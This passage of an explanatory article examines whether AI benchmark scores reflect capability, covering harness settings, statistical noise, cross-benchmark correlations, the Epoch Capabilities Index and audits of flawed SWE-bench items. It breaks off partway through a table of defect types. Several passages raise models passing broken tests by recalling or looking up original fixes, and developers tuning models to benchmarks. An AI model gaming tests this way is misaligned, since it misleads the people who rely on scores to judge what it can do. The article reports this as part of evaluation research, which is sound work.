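# Do AI benchmark scores measure capability? The dispute over idiosyncratic and systematic flaws

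## What does it mean for a benchmark score to be accurate?

An AI benchmark tests AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading the answers and combining the grades into a score. The tasks may be exam-style questions, programming problems or longer pieces of work at a computer. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and lawmakers have started to rely on them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for sorting AI models by systemic risk, and that developers of high-risk models have considerably more obligations.

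Most people read a benchmark score as a measure of ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers do the same, taking a high score on a mathematics benchmark to show an ability to do mathematics. Yet everyone in the field agrees that individual benchmarks have flaws. Some answer keys contain mistakes, some questions have leaked into training data, and some scores shift when a tester rewords the questions. Researchers disagree about how these flaws relate to one another. Many benchmarks taken together may still give an accurate picture if their flaws are unrelated, but not if the flaws skew scores in the same direction. Deciding between these views requires being clear about what a score consists of and what would make it accurate.

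### The parts of a benchmark

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an *item*. A simple multiple-choice item might ask which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, consists of 198 four-option items, all much harder than this one.

A benchmark's *harness* includes the instructions around each item, the model's settings, and the rules for how long the model may work and with what tools. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, compares how four public code libraries present the GPQA-Diamond items. One template ends with an instruction to think step by step, while another specifies that the last line must be "Answer:" followed by a letter. The default temperature, a setting that controls how much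 chance enters the model's choice of words, ranges from 0 in one library to 1 in another.

The *grader* then decides whether an answer passes. For the question about the atmosphere, the grader is an answer key (B) and a few lines of code that look for a letter in the model's reply. A model that writes "nitrogen" and no letter may fail, even though its answer is correct. Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code against a suite of tests, and benchmarks with free-form answers often use a second language model as the grader. A scoring rule then combines the grades, most often into the percentage of items passed. The number of items counted can also vary. OpenAI once reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, because it could not get the rest to run on its infrastructure.

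The harness no longer matters very much on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one model on GPQA-Diamond, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and with only 198 items those differences were not statistically significant. The harness matters much more on agentic benchmarks, where the model takes many steps and uses tools. Changing the software that operates the agent moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. The harness also includes the machine that runs the test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six allocations of computing resources after noticing that, under a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

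A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, so a percentage reported without the harness is incomplete. In October 2024, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released with a reported score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report them. Developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond have since come to match those from independent runs.

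### Performance and capability

A model's *performance* is what it did on a particular run in a particular harness. People usually want to know its *capability*, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. Capability can't be observed directly, only inferred from performance, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate how performance can differ from ability with a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Even if he can, he may do badly on a given afternoon because he is distracted or the light is poor. He could also lack the ability and still sort a whole tableful correctly, either because he has seen these same vases before and memorised the labels, or because he is separating worn vases from well-kept ones and the worn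 ones happen to be the forgeries. Luck is another possible explanation, though it becomes less plausible as the number of vases increases.

Language models provide cases of each kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot reply in the format of a false-belief test (a test of whether someone understands that another person is mistaken), but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model whose high scores for logical inference came largely from three crude rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples that researchers wrote to make those rules fail.

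Their own definition is roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The word is in quotation marks because the test for trying involves no claim about minds. A model's output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the tester changes something that affects the sum, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. For example, a model that is adding will answer 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, the answer should become 58, but if the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", it should remain 57. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question passes the original item but fails this check. The two philosophers admit that the test has limits. In translation, for instance, nearly any change to the input affects the task, and it is unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out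 memorization.

Harding and Sharadin reject using the same harness for every model. The same conditions can hamper one model more than another, so they argue that a fair comparison of capabilities looks for the conditions in which each model does best. Epoch AI warns that a tester who customises the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test, and considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparison. Both positions seem defensible, since a standard harness shows how models perform under equal conditions, while a tailored one comes closer to showing what each can do.

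### Order, level and construct

Whether a score is accurate depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. They might conclude at least three things: that model A is better than model B (*order*), that a model can do a given share of tasks of this kind (*level*), and that the score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to test (*construct*).

A benchmark score can be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in another. If a grader wrongly fails one in ten correct answers from every model, every score is too low but the ranking is unchanged. Similarly, a benchmark labelled "reasoning" might contain questions that a model with a good memory can answer without reasoning. It might still rank models correctly and accurately measure the share of such questions each can answer, even though its label misdescribes what the questions test.

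The level of a score is also ambiguous. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed items in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the items that could equally well have been included. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the estimate also depends on which items were chosen. NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of the work, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anyone who says that a model "can do 80% of graduate-level science questions" is making a claim about generalized accuracy, usually based on benchmark accuracy.

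Salaudeen and colleagues use the International Mathematical Olympiad to show how a test relates to a construct, the abstract ability it is meant to measure. If a system solves the olympiad's problems accurately, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which a tester could check directly. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert. That broader claim may well be true, but it needs more support than the olympiad result, because no single set of problems covers all of mathematical reasoning. Psychologists have a long-standing theory of the match between a test and its construct, which they call construct validity.

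### What a score is made of

Psychologists have the same trouble with questionnaires. An answer reflects the trait they are after, plus error from the question (confusing wording, say), plus error from the occasion (a tired respondent). Kearns carries this over to AI with the standard latent factor model, x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of observed scores, f the hidden abilities, L a table of how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e whatever is left over. The dispute about benchmarks turns on what kind of error there is, so it helps to split the error further:

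score = capability + distortion shared by many benchmarks + distortion peculiar to this benchmark + random noise

Capability here means the score a model would earn on a faultless test of the ability in question. Treating a benchmark score as capability plus shared and peculiar distortions is a simplification, since no score can pass 100%, but it keeps the terms separate. An *idiosyncratic flaw* affects a single benchmark and is unrelated to the errors in others, so it contributes to the peculiar distortion. A *systematic flaw* contributes to the shared distortion by pushing scores on many benchmarks in the same direction. Averaging over many benchmarks shrinks idiosyncratic errors but not systematic ones. If most flaws are idiosyncratic, the scores taken together are more trustworthy than any single benchmark. If most are systematic, adding benchmarks makes people more confident without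 correcting the error.

The same flaw can be idiosyncratic or systematic, depending on how many benchmarks have it. For example, a language model used as a grader may score some models' answers more generously than others'. This error is idiosyncratic if one benchmark uses the grader and systematic if forty do. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives the error a separate term in its model of such scores and shows that it can be reduced only by adding graders, not by adding test items. Flaws in test design can also be of either kind. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that a benchmark's ranking of models on gender bias agreed more with its own ranking on racial bias than with another benchmark's ranking on gender bias. The rankings seem to depend more on how the test was built than on what it was supposed to measure, and any benchmark that copies the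 design may have the same flaw.

Shared distortion is also hard to detect because, like real capability, it moves scores on different benchmarks up and down together, so agreement between benchmarks doesn't rule it out. Kearns runs into a version of this problem when fitting the usual factor model to a public leaderboard, where the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. How much a shared distortion matters also depends on the claim being made. Adding five points to every model's score makes the scores wrong but preserves the ranking, while adding ten points to one developer's models and none to another's can make the ranking wrong too.

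### How large is the noise?

Random noise is the best understood of the four terms. It comes mainly from the choice of items and from variation in the model's answers between runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool. If the items are also independent and a model passes a share p of n items, the textbook formula for the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n).

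A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose a second model scores 82% on the same test. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the lead would have to reach 5 points to pass the conventional threshold for significance. That requirement is too strict, because both models answered the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong. Comparing them item by item removes some of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made this comparison for a very large number of model pairs and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. The lead then has to be about 3.5 points. If the two models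 were equally good, a gap of two points or more would still appear about a quarter of the time. For a two-point lead to be significant with scores in this range, the benchmark would need roughly 1,500 items.

Testers can reduce the noise from the model's varying answers by running each item several times and averaging, but this doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference for a model scoring around 50% at 11 points with the crude method, and at 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

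The simple formula can understate the error when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. For DROP, a reading test of this type, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. Wang notes that leading agentic benchmarks are often small, with fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reports that the field still largely publishes scores without error bars.

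An error bar of this kind covers only the noise term. Using 50,000 items instead of 500 would reduce the standard error in the example from 1.8 points to under 0.2, but a faulty grader or leaked questions could still put the score off by ten points.

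## Why do many researchers trust benchmark scores?

The case for trusting benchmark scores starts with the fact that different benchmarks rank models in much the same order. If a science exam, a set of programming tasks and a collection of puzzles each had serious flaws of its own, and the scores mostly reflected those flaws, each test would rank the models differently. Comparing benchmarks can therefore expose some errors that error bars miss.

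### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models. A value of 1 means the orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in Epoch's fuller account of the method), the median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch also grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a fairly good guide to its rank in another.

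These figures probably overstate the agreement, as Epoch warns. Some pairs of benchmarks have only a handful of models in common. A wide range of release dates also tends to raise correlations, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. One of the measures in Epoch's comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while another covers only models released since December 2024, so the first will tend to show higher correlations whatever it tests.

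In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the effect of time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Kearns did something similar with model size, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. After he subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date and size therefore explain part of the agreement, but a model that scores higher than predicted on one test usually does so on others. Krakauer's sample is small. Kearns's subtasks all use multiple-choice questions, so some of the remaining agreement in his study may come from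 the shared format.

A correlation between benchmark scores may reflect shared distortions as well as capability. The statistics below describe what the scores have in common, but they do not show how much of it is capability.

### One component in many scores

Forty benchmarks make 780 pairs, too many correlations to read one by one. Principal component analysis condenses them. It gives each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible across models. This sum is the first component. Each later component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component would capture nearly all the variation if scores on every benchmark rose and fell together, but little more than the other components if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

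A large first principal component is another way of expressing high correlations between benchmarks, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. Suppose there are k benchmarks, scaled to have equal variance, and every pair has the same correlation r ≥ 0. The first component then captures a share (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. With 20 benchmarks, that is 5% if r is 0 and about 53% if r is 0.5.

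Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance in the scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Models high on this component therefore tend to do better on every benchmark. Epoch ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape, and only the first component clearly exceeded what chance produces. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with scores from the most similar models, which may exaggerate the common component somewhat.

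Other collections of scores give an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance. On Krakauer's five benchmarks, the first component explains 90%, or 77% after he removes the time trend. He gives 40–60% as the usual figure for human test batteries. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because they depend on which benchmarks and models are included, but each analysis finds a dominant first component.

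*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, however, treats the finding as a limitation of current testing because many benchmarks measure the same thing. This redundancy is useful for reliably estimating one general quantity, but it means that researchers interested in forty different abilities have less information than the number of benchmarks suggests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

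If most benchmarks reflect one common quantity, researchers should be able to put all models on a single scale. No individual benchmark can do this for long, because strong models all score close to 100% on an easy test and weak models all score close to zero on a hard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to combine benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for a public ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

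The method gives each model one number, its capability C. It gives each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores climb from there. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, models with capabilities of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 should score about 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The first half-unit of improvement adds 32 points and the last adds only 4, which is how the formula represents a benchmark near saturation.

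Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks. Suppose model P scores 80% on benchmark X and 20% on benchmark Y, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. According to the formula, P's capability is 1.39 units above X's difficulty and 1.39 below Y's, so Y is harder than X by 2.77 units. Suppose model Q was tested only on Y and scored 50%. Its capability equals Y's difficulty, which is 2.77 units above X's, so the formula predicts that Q would score 94% on X. This places P and Q on the same scale, even though Q was never tested on X.

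The real calculation does this for all the models and benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The public ECI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Setting these two scores doesn't settle whether a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks by Epoch's count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

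The current version uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. But the S-curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so perfect scores are awkward to handle. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that how the model treats those scores affects the results.

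### How well does one number predict scores?

Ho and colleagues tested their formula by withholding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the others. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variance (R² = 0.86), with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% did just as well, so the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Part of this success comes from mixing weak models with strong ones and easy tests with hard ones, which makes much of the variation easy to predict. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² within each benchmark was 0.71.

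The result also changed little when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times. The median estimate of yearly progress by the leading models was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. If the estimate had depended on a few defective benchmarks, removing them should have changed it much more.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether scores were inflated on benchmarks that developers may have tuned their models to. They estimated capabilities once from nine recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score, and again from ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of that size, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a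 modest effect, and it can't detect tuning that raises scores on both sets.

A harder test is whether the index can predict a measure it was not fitted to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon* by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the index does not use METR's benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models with known time horizons, then tested it on the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA-Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, which also tests software work, predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average.

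Combining benchmarks therefore seems to remove some of the error in each, as it should if many of their flaws are idiosyncratic. But the check used roughly ten models, and both capability and time horizon rise with release date, which inflates the fit for the reason Epoch gave about correlations. METR's tasks are also a benchmark, so the check shows that some tests predict another. They are also becoming less dependable as an outside measure, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

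Indexes built from other benchmarks give similar results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and a measure based on different benchmarks, across the 118 model versions that have both. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, two of the main results kept their direction when the researchers replaced the ECI with an index from Artificial Analysis, another testing organisation. The choice of benchmarks evidently matters little for a broad ranking of models that differ widely in ability.

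### Claudiness

A single number doesn't explain every regular pattern in benchmark scores. The second component in Epoch's analysis gives high positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch's analyst first read it as a mixture of skill at agentic tasks and weakness in vision and mathematics, and a colleague then recognised it as a description of Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

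Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than predicted from its capability number. On GeoBench, a test that involves interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better.

Epoch later began to publish separate scores for each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates each model's capability using only its scores in one subject, such as mathematics. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These scores can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so small differences mean little.

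The profile has persisted, at least in part. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a lead in software across most generations of Claude, but the shortfall in math had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports general ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads in software, 167 to 164.

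Such differences are small next to the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are 15 months apart, but they are as large as the general gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. A single number works well for comparing generations of models but is much less useful for choosing between rivals released in the same season, because which one is better can depend on the subject.

### One factor or several?

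Some researchers doubt that a single factor describes benchmark scores even approximately. Krakauer divided his models by release period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

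The periods contain eight and four models, and he accepts that so few models can't confirm a second factor. Saturation could also have caused the drop. Three of the four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval) were becoming easy for the best models by then, and when every score is close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise.

Krakauer also removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks and examined the correlations between the remainders. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he reads as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Most of that average follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. When a first component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary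 about equally, their average correlation must be near −1/4 whether or not models specialise. The pattern of individual correlations is more informative. MATH and GPQA-Diamond, which test harder reasoning, stayed positively correlated with each other, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which test school arithmetic and short programs.

Kearns's evidence comes from a far larger sample. His *structured capabilities model* changes the usual factor model by letting an AI model's size influence its abilities and by relating ability to score with an S-curve instead of a straight line. Under the usual model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance across the 19 subtasks, whereas under the new one, three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first factor matters most for simple counting and parsing tasks, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm or judging causes, and the third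 for tasks that require tracking a situation over several steps.

Kearns concludes that differences in model size created the illusion of a single factor. But his results suggest that the S-curve was the main reason he found three factors instead, because a version with the curve and without model size found almost the same ones, with 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors also rise with size, and his statistical model allows them to correlate, so a general tendency may still underlie them. The three-factor model had a lower average error than a method based on principal components on subtasks left out of the fit, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence yet that it predicts better.

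The number of factors also depends on who takes the tests. Most adults find visual puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy and do little better than chance on GPQA-Diamond, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both groups. A dominant general factor is therefore a feature of current language models as a group, which developers build in similar ways from similar data, and it may not hold for other kinds of mind or machine.

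### One deep ability or many separate ones?

Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of these abilities at once.

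Benchmark scores would look about the same in the deep world and the contingent world, but they would support different predictions about tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a high general score is a reason to expect good performance on an unfamiliar task, while in the contingent world it mainly shows how much developers have invested in the tasks they know about.

Psychologists have argued over a similar problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a general intelligence to explain it. Krakauer describes several rival theories. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap between tests can produce the same pattern. If there are many small, independent abilities and each test draws equally on a random 70% of them, any two tests will share many abilities and their scores will correlate at about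 0.7, although no general ability exists. In another theory, separate abilities help each other develop. In both cases the general factor is a useful summary of test results but doesn't cause them.

There are further possibilities with AI models because, as Krakauer points out, developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise them against known benchmarks, neither of which has a close equivalent in human testing.

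There are past examples of both worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text, and they beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because heavy investment in coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, but this isn't decisive either, because training on one kind of task may still improve performance on others.

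Epoch suggests testing this more directly by finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

*R^3-Bench* (2026) comes close to such a test. It measures how well a model divides a limited budget among several problems, compared with the best division possible given the problems it can solve separately. Models within 3 ECI points of each other differed in this skill about as much as models more than 4 points apart. In one mathematics setting, the model with the highest ECI fell furthest short of its own best result. This lack of correlation is weaker evidence for the contingent world than it appears, because the comparison covers only ten pairs of models, and judging each model against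 its own best removes much of the general ability that the ECI measures.

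## How many test items are broken, and which way do they push scores?

Finding broken items means checking them one by one, because correlations between benchmarks can't show whether a particular item has a correct answer key or a fair test. Auditors have looked most closely at two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and found faults in a sizeable share of the items in both. Some faults make correct answers fail and others let wrong answers pass, so counting broken items isn't enough to tell whether scores are too low or too high.

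### How a SWE-bench item works

Programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Another programmer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes tests of the new behaviour. Each SWE-bench item is based on an issue that programmers had already resolved this way in one of 12 Python projects.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees, and the patch must pass every test in both. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once a patch solves the problem. The second group passes both before and after the original fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken something else.

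The hidden tests come from the original pull request, so they check one programmer's fix, and another correct fix may differ in its details. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a library for building websites. The issue to be fixed is that a date-selection widget crashes when someone submits an enormous year, month or day. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't mentioned in the issue. For other invalid dates, the widget returns what the user entered. A patch that does the same for enormous numbers would prevent the crash but fail the item.

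OpenAI tried to remove such items from SWE-bench in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 items, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of the items as SWE-bench Verified.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark, so it audited 138 items that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited items.

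The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited items, was an overly strict test that required an implementation detail the issue didn't mention. For example, one issue from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for its diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function causes an import error and fails before the tests check its behavior.

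Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. In an item from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the description given to the model covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 items OpenAI audited because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, though people often misread it as a share of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 items, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, so the full number may be higher. But o3 solved those items reliably, so few of them can have tests that reject most correct patches. They could still have tests that are too weak, which an audit of failures is unlikely to reveal.

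If no patch written from the description alone could pass the 82 flawed items, a model using only the descriptions could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the leading score at the time. Models can sometimes pass a flawed item by guessing the expected detail, and OpenAI's separate probe of memorisation suggested that they can also pass by recalling the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

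### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public items. They were built from code changes in much the same way, but the tasks are longer and each issue has written requirements added. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

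An automated filter first flagged 286 items as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those items in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken items, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each item and formed a view of it before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken items, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

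Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of the whole benchmark. They may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 items that the filter let through. Outsiders also can't check the individual judgements. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks without the labels for each item.

The audit's figures imply that the best model passed many broken items. It passed 80.3% of 731 items, or 587. If 200 items are broken, 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones even if it passed every sound one. With the engineers' count of 249 broken items, 482 are sound and the minimum rises to 105.

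The model could have passed some broken items without cheating. Some have low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 items, in this category. For 9.4%, about 69 items, it was the label the engineers chose most often. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken items by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers'. It could have earned some of those passes fairly by making the same choice as the original programmer, especially where the existing code hints at it. It could also have remembered the fix or found it online. The pass rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

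A team from Scale AI, which publishes the benchmark, and Reflection AI has since revised the public items. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing 391 of the 731 items and discarding 89. Whenever reviewers rewrote an instruction to fix a confirmed defect, a second engineer who had seen neither the original item nor its solution had to solve the item from the new text and pass the hidden tests.

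The team changed 480 items, 66% of the benchmark. That is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but it includes much smaller defects. For 223 items, the team changed only the grading files, often so that the grader would run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's test suite.

On the 642 remaining items, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4%, and even the weakest of the eleven systems tested passes 87.2%. One repaired item asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test required "Sample", while models reasonably used "Sample.app". No system in the team's earlier runs had solved the item. After the team added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems it tried solved it.

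Defective items evidently caused many of the best models' failures, but the jump to 99.4% isn't a reliable measure of how many. The team dropped 89 items, the repaired instructions give more detail, and the models are newer than most of those with published scores on the old version. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have seen the original fixes in training.

### Strict tests and weak tests

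The revision of SWE-Bench Pro gives the fullest count of defects by type. Dan and colleagues assigned each changed item to one category, based on the main edit it needed, and explained which types of defect make correct solutions fail and which make items too easy.

| Main defect | Items repaired or discarded | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or environment fails correct patches | 247 | Lowers |
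| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | Lowers |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Tests miss part of the task | 34 | Raises |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 22 | Raises |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

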